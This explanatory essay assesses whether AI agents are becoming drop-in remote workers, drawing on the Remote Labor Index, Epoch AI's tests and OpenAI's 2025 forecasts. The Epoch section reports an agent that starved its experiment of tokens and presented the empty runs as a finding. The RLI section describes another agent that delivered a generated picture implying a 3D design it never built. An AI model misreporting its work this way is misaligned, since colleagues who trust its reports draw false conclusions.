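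Agents are better at finding a passage on request than at recognizing that it matters. Luna, the agent that manages a shop for Andon Labs, had its attendance policy on file but ignored it until the company's staff prompted it to look. On OSWorld 2.0, agents did worst on tasks that depend on facts the instructions leave out. The agent must work these out, keep them up to date, or choose between them when records conflict. Much of what a bookkeeper learns in her first month consists of such facts.

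This is probably the least complete of the three pieces. Aschenbrenner proposed having models store and read background information, and developers have largely solved that. But an experienced employee also uses the information without being reminded, and Aschenbrenner's proposal did not separately address this.

### The "sonic boom"

Aschenbrenner also thought the economic gains from AI could jump when the drop-in worker arrived, because firms would not yet have realised much of the value of earlier models. A firm might spend two years on the tedious work, or "schlep", of adapting to those models. If a true drop-in worker arrived in the meantime, the firm could give it the job instead. He called this a "sonic boom" effect, though he thought it only plausible and expected the jump to be "somewhat discontinuous".

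In two later cases, people rearranged the work around the agent, which supports Aschenbrenner's point about the "schlep" of integrating AI. Claude's office shop improved only after Anthropic gave the agent new tools and rules, and Andon Labs built a second system to watch Luna.

Businesses do seem to have gained from AI in the meantime. The accountants in the Stanford research, for example, already worked faster with it. Customers also spend a lot on AI. Aschenbrenner had sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *A Two-Year Scorecard*, a June 2026 review of his predictions, rated actual revenue as well behind that, with OpenAI above $25 billion and Anthropic at $19 to 20 billion in the spring. In August, Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion, so together they passed his figure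 only a little late.

Spending is an imperfect measure of gains, because some customers pay for what they hope AI will do. But firms were spending this much when no drop-in worker was available. If the boom comes, it will therefore start from a higher base than the word "boom" suggests.

Nobody can test the jump until a drop-in worker exists. Even then, the rise may be slower because a firm would still have to decide whether to give the agent its bank login, though it wouldn't have to connect the agent to its software. The firm would probably want to watch the agent for some months first, as it would with a new employee.

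### Three reviews of the essay

In June 2025, Nathan Delisle audited Aschenbrenner's forecast of growth in effective compute, checking each source of growth separately. According to the scorecard, Delisle found the predicted pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. The audit helps show whether compute grew as predicted, but a model with all of that compute can still fail at tasks such as keeping track of a delivery.

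Jamie Harris published a broader evaluation in March 2026. Harris wrote the prompts and chose the framing, Claude searched for evidence and did the analysis, and Google's Gemini criticised the result in two rounds. The evaluation's most generous estimate of AI revenue was about $60 billion. It also concluded that models had reached the predicted benchmark scores without the shocking leap that Aschenbrenner described.

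The June scorecard also relied heavily on AI. Its author estimates that more than 30% of the text is AI-generated and says Claude helped draft it and gathered the evidence behind each verdict. The author rated three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The author left AGI by 2027 open because agents were strong at coding but nobody had shown one doing AI research from start to finish by itself.

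The scorecard's most relevant verdict on the remote worker forecast is about Aschenbrenner's claim, in the essay's introduction, that machines would "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. The scorecard's author rated this claim as on track, mainly because GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge work, but promised to change the verdict to wrong if models still couldn't complete most entry-level office tasks by the end of 2026 without a person correcting their work.

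That condition is much stricter than the evidence for the original verdict. Even the higher entry for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 is only 44.3%. That benchmark's tasks are not a fair sample of entry-level work, and the Remote Labor Index is a closer test because it gives agents real freelance projects. Still, the scorecard's author seems to have graded the claim on benchmark scores while knowing that finished work was the better standard.

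These reviews aren't three independent opinions, because the scorecard draws on the other two and Claude did much of the work on two of the three. Dubach, who considered evidence up to May 2026, also found that the forecasts about computing and energy had mostly held up, while those about politics mostly hadn't.

### How the forecast scores

Aschenbrenner's deadline is 31 December 2027, a little over a year away.

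| Kind of claim | What would count as success by the end of 2027 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Product claim | A business can buy an agent sold as a worker | Met |
| Task claim | An agent alone completes projects that take a person weeks | Not yet due |
| Role claim | An agent joins a company and holds almost any remote job | Not yet due |

The product claim is met because vendors such as CollectivIQ already sell agents with job titles, but Aschenbrenner forecast more than this. He described an agent that goes through onboarding and then completes large projects by itself, which is both a task claim and a role claim.

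AI did not stop at expert chatbots, which was one of the failures he feared. Agents can operate a computer and work for hours, and the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 20.6% to between 31% and 44% in about five months. If agents keep improving at that pace, one could plausibly complete long software projects alone by the end of 2027. His definition of AGI also uses software work as its standard.

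"Basically all cognitive jobs" is a far larger claim, and it looks unlikely to come true in time. The agents of June 2026 finished none of the tasks that take a person an afternoon, and even an agent that could would be far from able to replace a bookkeeper for a year. If that part of the forecast fails, Aschenbrenner can fairly point to his warning about error bars, but the warning is a weaker defense of "We are on course", which he wrote without hedging.

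## Agents tested on paid work: the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's own jobs

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests the task claim more directly than the earlier benchmarks, because agents attempt projects that professionals have already completed, mostly for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that warns about the risks of AI, built it with Scale AI, a company that sells data to AI developers. At its release in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By November 2026 the best score was reportedly 41.3%. That month Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

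### How the index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and dropped 21 that a benchmark couldn't easily handle. They hired 358 freelancers through job posts in the other 43 and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 Upwork jobs. The team collected 550 projects and, after several rounds of checks, kept 240 in 23 categories. About 30 of these come from work that the researchers found elsewhere online and used with the maker's permission.

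Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000. The team published ten projects as examples and keeps the other 230 private so that developers can't train models on them.

The agent receives the brief, the input files and a list of file formats the evaluators can open, then works until it hands in its files. Evaluators compare its work with the professional's, pick one of three ratings within a fixed time, and write down their reasons.

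- The lowest rating is for work that doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would refuse it.
- The middle rating is for work that satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work".
- The top rating is for work that meets the same conditions and is also better overall than the professional's.

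The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the middle or top rating. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators rate each project and the majority decides. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025), published by Semafor, reported that the evaluators at launch came from a panel of 40. Scale AI gives their rate of agreement as 94.4%. This is weak evidence of reliable judgment, because almost every project failed at launch, and evaluators who rejected everything would have agreed 100% of the time. Disagreements matter more now that the best agent passes about two projects in five.

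The scale has no obvious place for work that is slightly worse than the professional's but good enough for the client. The automation rate may therefore understate what clients would buy, since a café might gladly take a plainer logo at a tenth of the price. Even a competent freelancer who did the same 240 projects would probably score below 100%, because some of her work would fall short of the original.

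Mazeika and colleagues first tried to grade the work using a detailed checklist for each project. They gave this up because work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

### A floor plan and a bathroom

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, describes three models' attempts at an architecture project. The client supplies 12 files, including a scan of the official plan of the property, photos of the site and measurements. He wants a clean floor plan with dimensions, options for arranging the furniture, and photorealistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom. An architect would work out the room sizes from the scan and the measurements, draw the plan, build a 3D model of the bathroom, and produce the pictures from it.

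GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was bare and misshapen. An evaluator who looked only at the picture might have passed the work without noticing that the agent had never designed the room shown. A builder working from the files would have found that the model didn't match the picture.

Claude Fable 5 produced the best floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept its work as finished. It reached the same verdict on Fable 5's other two examples. One was an engagement ring redesigned for a stone of a different shape, which looked good at first, but the evaluators then noticed that the prongs holding the stone were crude. The other was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, which the agent had to make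 from only a recorded voiceover.

### What the index leaves out

The team excluded work that requires contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also left out physical work, back-end programming and jobs that produce files its grading software can't display.

The briefs also make the projects easier than they were for the original freelancers. The freelancer who did each job supplied the brief, and the researchers checked that it contained enough information to complete the work. A real client might ask for a bathroom that feels bigger and mention only after seeing a first draft that his mother uses a wheelchair. In the RLI, any such requirement that matters is in the brief from the start.

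The RLI provides evidence about whether agents can complete tasks, but little about whether they can fill a role, because each project ends when the agent hands in its files and mistakes don't carry over to the next one. An agent that passed all 240 projects might still be unable to keep one client satisfied for a year.

Epoch AI reviews other organisations' benchmarks as well as running its own. Its review, *Remote Labor Index*, rates the RLI "Not enough info", which means that Epoch could not reach a verdict on the benchmark's quality. Keeping projects private is a sensible precaution, but it makes the grading hard for outsiders to check.

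### How the first agents failed

Scale AI sorted the failures of the agents it tested at launch into four types.

| Fault | Share of failed projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childish or amateurish images, code or 3D models |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | Missing files, videos that stop early |
| Technical faults | 17.6% | Empty or corrupt files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house whose design changes between views |

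The shares add up to more than 100% because some projects had several faults. An agent could have caught many of the incomplete and corrupt deliverables by opening its files before submitting them. Poor quality is harder to fix, since an agent that produces a childish drawing may not be able to recognize the problem.

The few successes were mostly in creating sound effects, separating a voice from music, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports, and finding data. In several of these, an agent can do most of the job with one well-chosen tool. For instance, it can make a logo with a good image generator, but a set of drawings that must be consistent with each other requires much more than generating one picture.

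### From 2.5% to a reported 41.3%

The published rates correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which shows how few successes the early scores depend on.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
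| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (reported) | 41.3% | 99 |

The Center for AI Safety first gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluators could assess only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% implies that it passed three of them.

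The score for Fable 5.2 comes second-hand from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen that cites the leaderboard of 10 November. Claude Opus 5.5 was next with 21.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.9% and Gemini 4 Argon with 17.1%. Scale AI's leaderboard from July, with Fable 5 in first place, is too early to confirm any of these scores. The site probably copied the table correctly, because all five scores are possible with 240 projects, and only about a quarter of percentages with one decimal place are.

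### Better models or a better set-up

The agents tested in 2026 also had better tools and larger budgets than those tested in 2025. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 per project and worked either from a command line or by clicking through a screen. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was running Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex, scaffolds that programmers use every day, and had added a tool for operating the screen. Each agent had a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics chip when it needed one. The spending limit rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

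The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, and the first agent revises until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. This addresses a weakness of the early agents, which handed in broken files without looking at them. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results but did not say by how much, and it has not yet studied the effect of larger budgets.

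The July scores still allow a rough estimate of how much the new set-up helped. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both tested with it, scored about two and four percentage points more than Opus 4.6 had under the old one. Those gains include any improvement in the models themselves, so if the new set-up helped every model equally, it explains no more than about four of the nearly 12 points by which Fable 5 beat Opus 4.6. But a stronger model might make better use of a critic's comments, and Fable 5 also had a larger budget. The estimate therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that most of the improvement by July came from better models.

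It is harder to say the same about the jump from Fable 5.1's 17.9% to Fable 5.2's 41.3%. Welingelichte Kringen mentions a 24-hour limit and a budget for each project, but not the size of the budget. If the Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5.2 a larger budget or a better scaffold, some of the jump came from that and not from the model.

### Does the score double every three months?

The Center for AI Safety said in November that the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The end points fit the first claim, since going from 6 projects to 99 in a little over 12 months is a 16.5-fold increase, or about four doublings.

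The trend depends heavily on the latest model. Without Fable 5.2, the best score in November would have been 21.3%, which is about three doublings over the same period, or one every four months. With Fable 5.2 included, the doubling time would be about 2.7 months if Manus had passed four projects instead of six, and about 3.6 months if it had passed nine. Either could easily have happened by luck. The changes to the set-up add more uncertainty, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of three or four months.

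As Welingelichte Kringen points out, a percentage can't keep doubling. At the Center for AI Safety's pace, the score would reach about 83% in February 2027 and pass 100% in early March. A more sensible projection uses the odds, the number of projects passed divided by the number failed. The odds rose 27-fold, from 6/234 at launch to 99/141 in November, and another year at that pace would take the score to about 95%. This assumes that the remaining projects are as easy for agents as the ones they have already passed, and a single year of results under changing conditions is a poor basis for that assumption.

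The RLI is too narrow to support the claim about all remote work. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, none of which involve client contact, and freelance projects are a small part of the work people do from home.

### What a 41% success rate would save

Mazeika and colleagues also estimate how much money agents would save. Their measure, called autoflation, is the fall in the total cost of all the projects if a client uses the cheapest successful method for each one:

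autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method) ÷ (total cost using people)

If the agent fails a project, the calculation uses the freelancer's price and leaves out the cost of the failed attempt. It therefore assumes the client knows in advance, or finds out for free, which projects the agent will fail.

Suppose a company has ten projects that would cost $200 each from a freelancer. An agent costs $50 per attempt and succeeds on four. Autoflation counts $200 for the four successes and $1,200 for freelancers to do the other six, a total of $1,400 instead of $2,000, or a saving of 30%. It leaves out the $300 spent on the six failed attempts, which raises the total to $1,700 and reduces the saving to 15%. If checking each of the ten deliverables also takes $30 worth of someone's time, the company saves nothing.

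Checking may be a large cost in practice. An employer doesn't normally expect to check every file from an experienced freelancer as thoroughly as an agent's work. Jones reports a survey of 1,150 US workers, by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, in which 40% said they had received low-quality AI-generated work in the previous month that they or a colleague then had to spend time redoing. The figures in the example are invented, though, and an agent that costs $5 would save money even with a low success rate.

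### Why people still do the grading

Since human evaluation is slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge, an agent that opened both sets of files in the appropriate programs and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The researchers adjusted the judge until its combined pass rate for four older models matched the 3.3% that human evaluators had given them. They then used it on two models that had not been part of the adjustment.

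| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its real score, and Opus 4.8 more than twice. It still ranked the models in almost the right order, so it could help researchers compare models, but not measure how much work they can do.

The Center for AI Safety says that an AI judge must be good at using professional software to judge a project properly, which is what agents are worst at. In the case of GPT-5.5's bathroom, only a judge that opens the 3D model can tell that the picture is a fake. The critic in the new set-up is also an agent, so it probably overlooks some of the same faults. That would help explain how work can satisfy the critic and then fail with the human evaluators.

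The researchers also found that agents did no worse on projects that take people longer, and if anything did slightly better. Time horizons rest on the assumption that success falls as tasks get longer, and on OSWorld 2.0 agents did much worse on longer tasks. The results probably differ because the RLI mixes many kinds of work. Agents still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which may not take a professional long, but current models finished in minutes some digital art and code that would have taken a person hours.

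### GDPval and Agents' Last Exam

Models have scored much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of knowledge work. GPT-5.4 scored about 83% there, while the later GPT-5.5 passed only 6.25% of the projects in the RLI. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as the work most similar to theirs, but say that it covers particular kinds of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. In their view, high scores there show that AI can help people with their work, not that it can complete whole projects. They have an interest in the contrast, since they built the competing test, but a gap this large does suggest that results depend heavily on the choice of work. OpenAI also provides an automated grader for GDPval, which agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other. OpenAI warns that it is "not a full substitute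 for industry expert graders". For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI used an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but this is OpenAI's own result on its own test.

Agents' Last Exam is a set of 122 multi-step assignments. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, on a measure that gives partial credit. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 were therefore almost level, whereas Fable 5.2 reportedly passed about twice as many RLI projects as GPT-6 Astra. The two tests contain different work, and the comparison is rough because Fable 5.2's score covers only 113 assignments, as the leaderboard excluded nine on which another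 model had stepped in. Still, partial credit may be hiding a difference in how often the two agents finish assignments, as it can on OSWorld 2.0.

### Epoch's own jobs

In February 2026, Epoch AI senior researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents a selection of his own tasks to see whether they could do his job. The agents failed every task, though Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

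Epoch then ran a larger test in October, giving six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the background a new hire would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. This test is closer to the idea of a drop-in worker than the RLI is, because the model has to find out for itself how the organisation does things.

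The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge a person's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected every one of these outputs or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that 65% does not mean two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria.

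In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their token limits so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A mistake like this can do more damage than a missing section, because a colleague who trusts the report has no reason to look for it and would draw a false conclusion. Fable 5.1's errors in graphic design were easier to spot. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

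Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found the same difference between partial and complete success in its AA-Briefcase benchmark. The benchmark's projects represent several weeks of office work, with thousands of source files such as emails, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of the criteria but satisfied all of them on only 3% of the tasks. Strong models usually met the brief's obvious requirements, but they missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

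Epoch now partly automates one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, so the researchers took the task out of the test. That fits the objection that software can take over tasks without filling a job. Similarly, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites polling that found people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task.

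In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

### Why 41% and "none" can both be right

A model can complete 41% of freelance projects and still fall short of an employer's standard, because the RLI counts individual projects while Epoch's November verdict applies to each model as a whole. An employer would be unlikely to keep a researcher who did acceptable work only two times in five. Fable 5.2 may have completed some of Epoch's tasks well and still failed to meet the standard.

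Epoch's method also makes it hard for a model to pass, because Epoch removed the chart task once a model could do it, leaving only tasks that AI hadn't yet mastered. That is reasonable for finding out what work is left for people, but it means "none" is not a fair summary of everything AI can do at Epoch.

Chance may explain some of the October result. Fable 5.1 passed 17.9% of projects on the RLI. If it had the same chance of passing each of 11 unrelated tasks, it would fail all of them about one time in nine. Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%. At that rate, the chance of 11 failures would be about one in 350, so bad luck would be a poor explanation if it failed every task.

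Epoch's tasks also depend more on judgement and on knowing the organisation's habits than RLI projects do. An RLI project comes with a complete brief, and evaluators assess only whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The RLI's freelancers had to meet high standards too. But an agent with a good image generator can sometimes produce a logo without understanding the client's business, whereas it has to understand what Epoch wants to find out before it can plan a useful experiment.

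If the 41.3% is correct, the claim that agents will deliver work to a paid professional's standard was partly met by November 2026. Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 has fared worse, at least by the June scorecard's condition about entry-level office tasks. Neither test uses a fair sample of such tasks, many of which are easier than designing an experiment. But 41.3% is less than half, and Epoch's staff would have had to correct everything the best models submitted in October.

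## OpenAI's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025

In the blog post *Reflections* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". According to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025), the post appeared on 6 January. Aschenbrenner had forecast something similar by the end of 2027.

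### Two claims in one sentence

The workforce claim is that agents will work alongside employees. It can mean that vendors will sell such agents, that agents will finish paid work, or that they will hold jobs. The output claim is that agents will lead companies to produce noticeably more, or something different. Either claim could come true without the other. A company could give an agent a job that barely affects its output, and programmers could produce far more using agents that nobody would call colleagues.

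Altman worded the forecast cautiously. He wrote "may", and "the first AI agents" could mean a few agents at a few firms. He also put "join the workforce" in quotation marks, so he may not have meant it literally. But in the previous sentence he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and readers took the forecast as similarly confident. NDTV reported that agents "will" join the workforce.

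Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, made a more confident but narrower forecast. In Davos on 21 January, he said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", according to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). His examples were filling out forms and booking restaurant tables, and he said, "We're going to be able to do that, no question." An agent could do these errands perfectly and still be unable to work as a bookkeeper.

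By March, Weil's view was closer to Altman's forecast. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025) quotes him as saying that a user could have ChatGPT "go off and do a bunch of work", and that people would start asking how many agents they could have solving problems for them.

### Operator, ChatGPT agent and Codex

OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, two days after Weil spoke in Davos. Operator carried out tasks in a web browser by clicking and typing. OpenAI called it a "research preview", and according to Axios (2025), Operator offered only slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order groceries.

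In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could take on longer tasks for subscribers, such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. Citing a person with knowledge of the work, The Information reported in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* that the agent's weekly users fell from four million around the launch, about 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying subscribers, to fewer than one million a few months later.

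One of OpenAI's internal goals was for 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. If that meant all 680 million users, most of whom paid nothing, the agent reached only 0.6% of them at its peak. If it meant paying subscribers, the agent passed the goal at launch. Either way, it then lost most of its users.

OpenAI also halved the revenue it expected from agents in 2025, from about $2.8 billion to $1.4 billion. The original projection suggests that the company took the forecast more seriously than Altman's "may" implied.

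The source told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. That is plausible, but it puts much of the blame on customers. When an agent buys the wrong ingredients, its user also has more work than if she had done the shopping herself, and she may not use it again.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an easier job because programmers already keep lists of bugs to fix, can run tests to check a fix, and can undo a bad change before customers see it. By July 2025, Codex and its rivals were submitting code to GitHub, where programmers share and review code, faster than people could review it, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025).

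### Newport's verdict a year later

Just after the year ended, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for the *New Yorker*, concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that agents had not lived up to the promises. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He accepted that coding agents were impressive, but said nothing like them had appeared for other kinds of work.

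Most of this was fair in December 2025. Manus, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index that autumn, completed 2.5% of its freelance projects. But Newport set coding agents aside too easily. He described Claude Code and Codex as achievements of previous years that had raised hopes for 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI actually released Claude Code and the Codex agent in 2025. These agents are the best evidence for Altman's forecast.

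His claim about other kinds of work has held up less well. By November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects include design, animation and architecture, was reportedly 41.3%. Agents now rarely get stuck on a drop-down menu, though they still lose track of requirements in longer office tasks. Newport also quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said the technology behind these agents would never deliver what the companies promised. The agents that improved in 2026 still run on large language models, so Marcus's prediction now looks much less safe.

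Newport's broader conclusion, that nobody knows how to build a digital employee, has held up better. Luna forgot the attendance policy it had written for its own shop, and none of the models Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for staff. Newport also cited OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who preferred to call this the "Decade of the Agent". That phrase is consistent with the progress of 2026 and doesn't imply that a drop-in worker is close.

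### What companies report about their earnings

Many companies were disappointed with AI even before Altman's forecast. According to Axios' *Fierce debate at Davos over AI's business value* (2025), they had launched pilot projects but struggled to find any company-wide benefit.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for its report *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of those at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling meant having gone beyond a pilot in at least one function, such as IT or marketing. The share at smaller companies stayed at about 22%. Companies that were scaling agents had usually done so in only part of the business. For any given function, at most about 12% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents.

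In 2026, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their company's earnings before interest and tax. According to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, 39% had said so in McKinsey's 2025 survey, and most of them put the effect at less than 5% of earnings. Stanford economist Nick Bloom, who advises Upwork, said in a 2026 Upwork press release that most of the nearly 6,000 executives he and his colleagues surveyed reported little measurable impact from AI.

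The McKinsey figures are rough because respondents judged their own companies and the question about earnings covered all AI, including chatbots. More importantly, earnings are a poor measure of output. If every law firm uses agents to write contracts faster and clients then bargain down the price, the firms produce more and earn the same. Flat earnings are weaker evidence against Altman's output claim than they seem, though they show that most companies haven't found a large advantage over their competitors.

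Other answers in the survey suggest that output has changed in one respect, with companies making more of their own software. About a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build one with coding agents. The change extends to industries such as healthcare and energy.

The survey also offers little support for the "drop-in" idea. Only 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of that 6% said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows for AI, against a quarter of the other respondents. The 6% were only 92 people, and better-run companies may be more likely both to redesign their workflows and to profit from AI. But the same pattern appeared in Claude's office shop.

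McKinsey's sample overstates how common AI is. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for companies with revenue above $1 billion, whereas most American firms are small. The Census figure covers any use of AI, so the share of American firms with agents is presumably lower.

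### A company that doubled its pull requests

Software companies are the best place to look for a change in output, because agents are strongest at coding and programmers record nearly everything they do. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it adds the change to the product.

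The company gave its staff AI coding tools without spending limits, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound on what an average company could expect. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The main results are based on the 564 developers active for at least three months.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of the increase, since new projects, better management or pressure to hit the target could also have raised the number. Early adopters were also much more productive before they had AI, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would overstate the tools' effect.

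He and colleagues therefore measured how much each developer's monthly output changed after she began to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while coworkers who don't use AI go from 20 to 24. The method attributes to AI the difference between her 50% rise and their 20% rise. It assumes that without AI, her output would have changed as theirs did.

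With this kind of comparison, their preferred estimate of the effect at April 2026 levels of use is 1.46 times. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and the rest built up as they used it more. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with those who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains since adoption of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They are probably right, but this means the estimated gain depends heavily on the method.

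The researchers also checked whether developers were gaming the target, for instance by splitting one change into several pull requests. The median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61. Pull requests that added new features rose to 2.1 times their earlier number per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Much of the growth came after 2025, the year in Altman's forecast. The share of pull requests that the company attributed to AI rose most steeply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the company reached its target only in April 2026. AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain that could have been due to chance. Many companies depend on old code, so they may see a smaller change for some time.

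### Why more code didn't bring as much more software

He and colleagues did not measure the value of the extra code. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang came closer by comparing several stages of software development. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

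Much of the difference probably comes from the work that surrounds writing code, which can cancel out the time an agent saves. In a hypothetical example, a new feature takes ten working days, with three to write it, two to review it, and five to plan, test and release it. An agent that triples the speed of writing cuts the total to eight days, so the team can release 25% more features in the same time. But if reviewers then have more code to read and review takes twice as long, the total is ten days again.

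At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also approved more changes without writing a comment. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but it doesn't capture faults that nobody noticed.

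Reviewers elsewhere have struggled too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of the pull requests that agents submitted to popular GitHub projects had no recorded review. Human pull requests often go unreviewed too. In the data for *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 75% of them had no explicit review, compared with 58% of those by agents.

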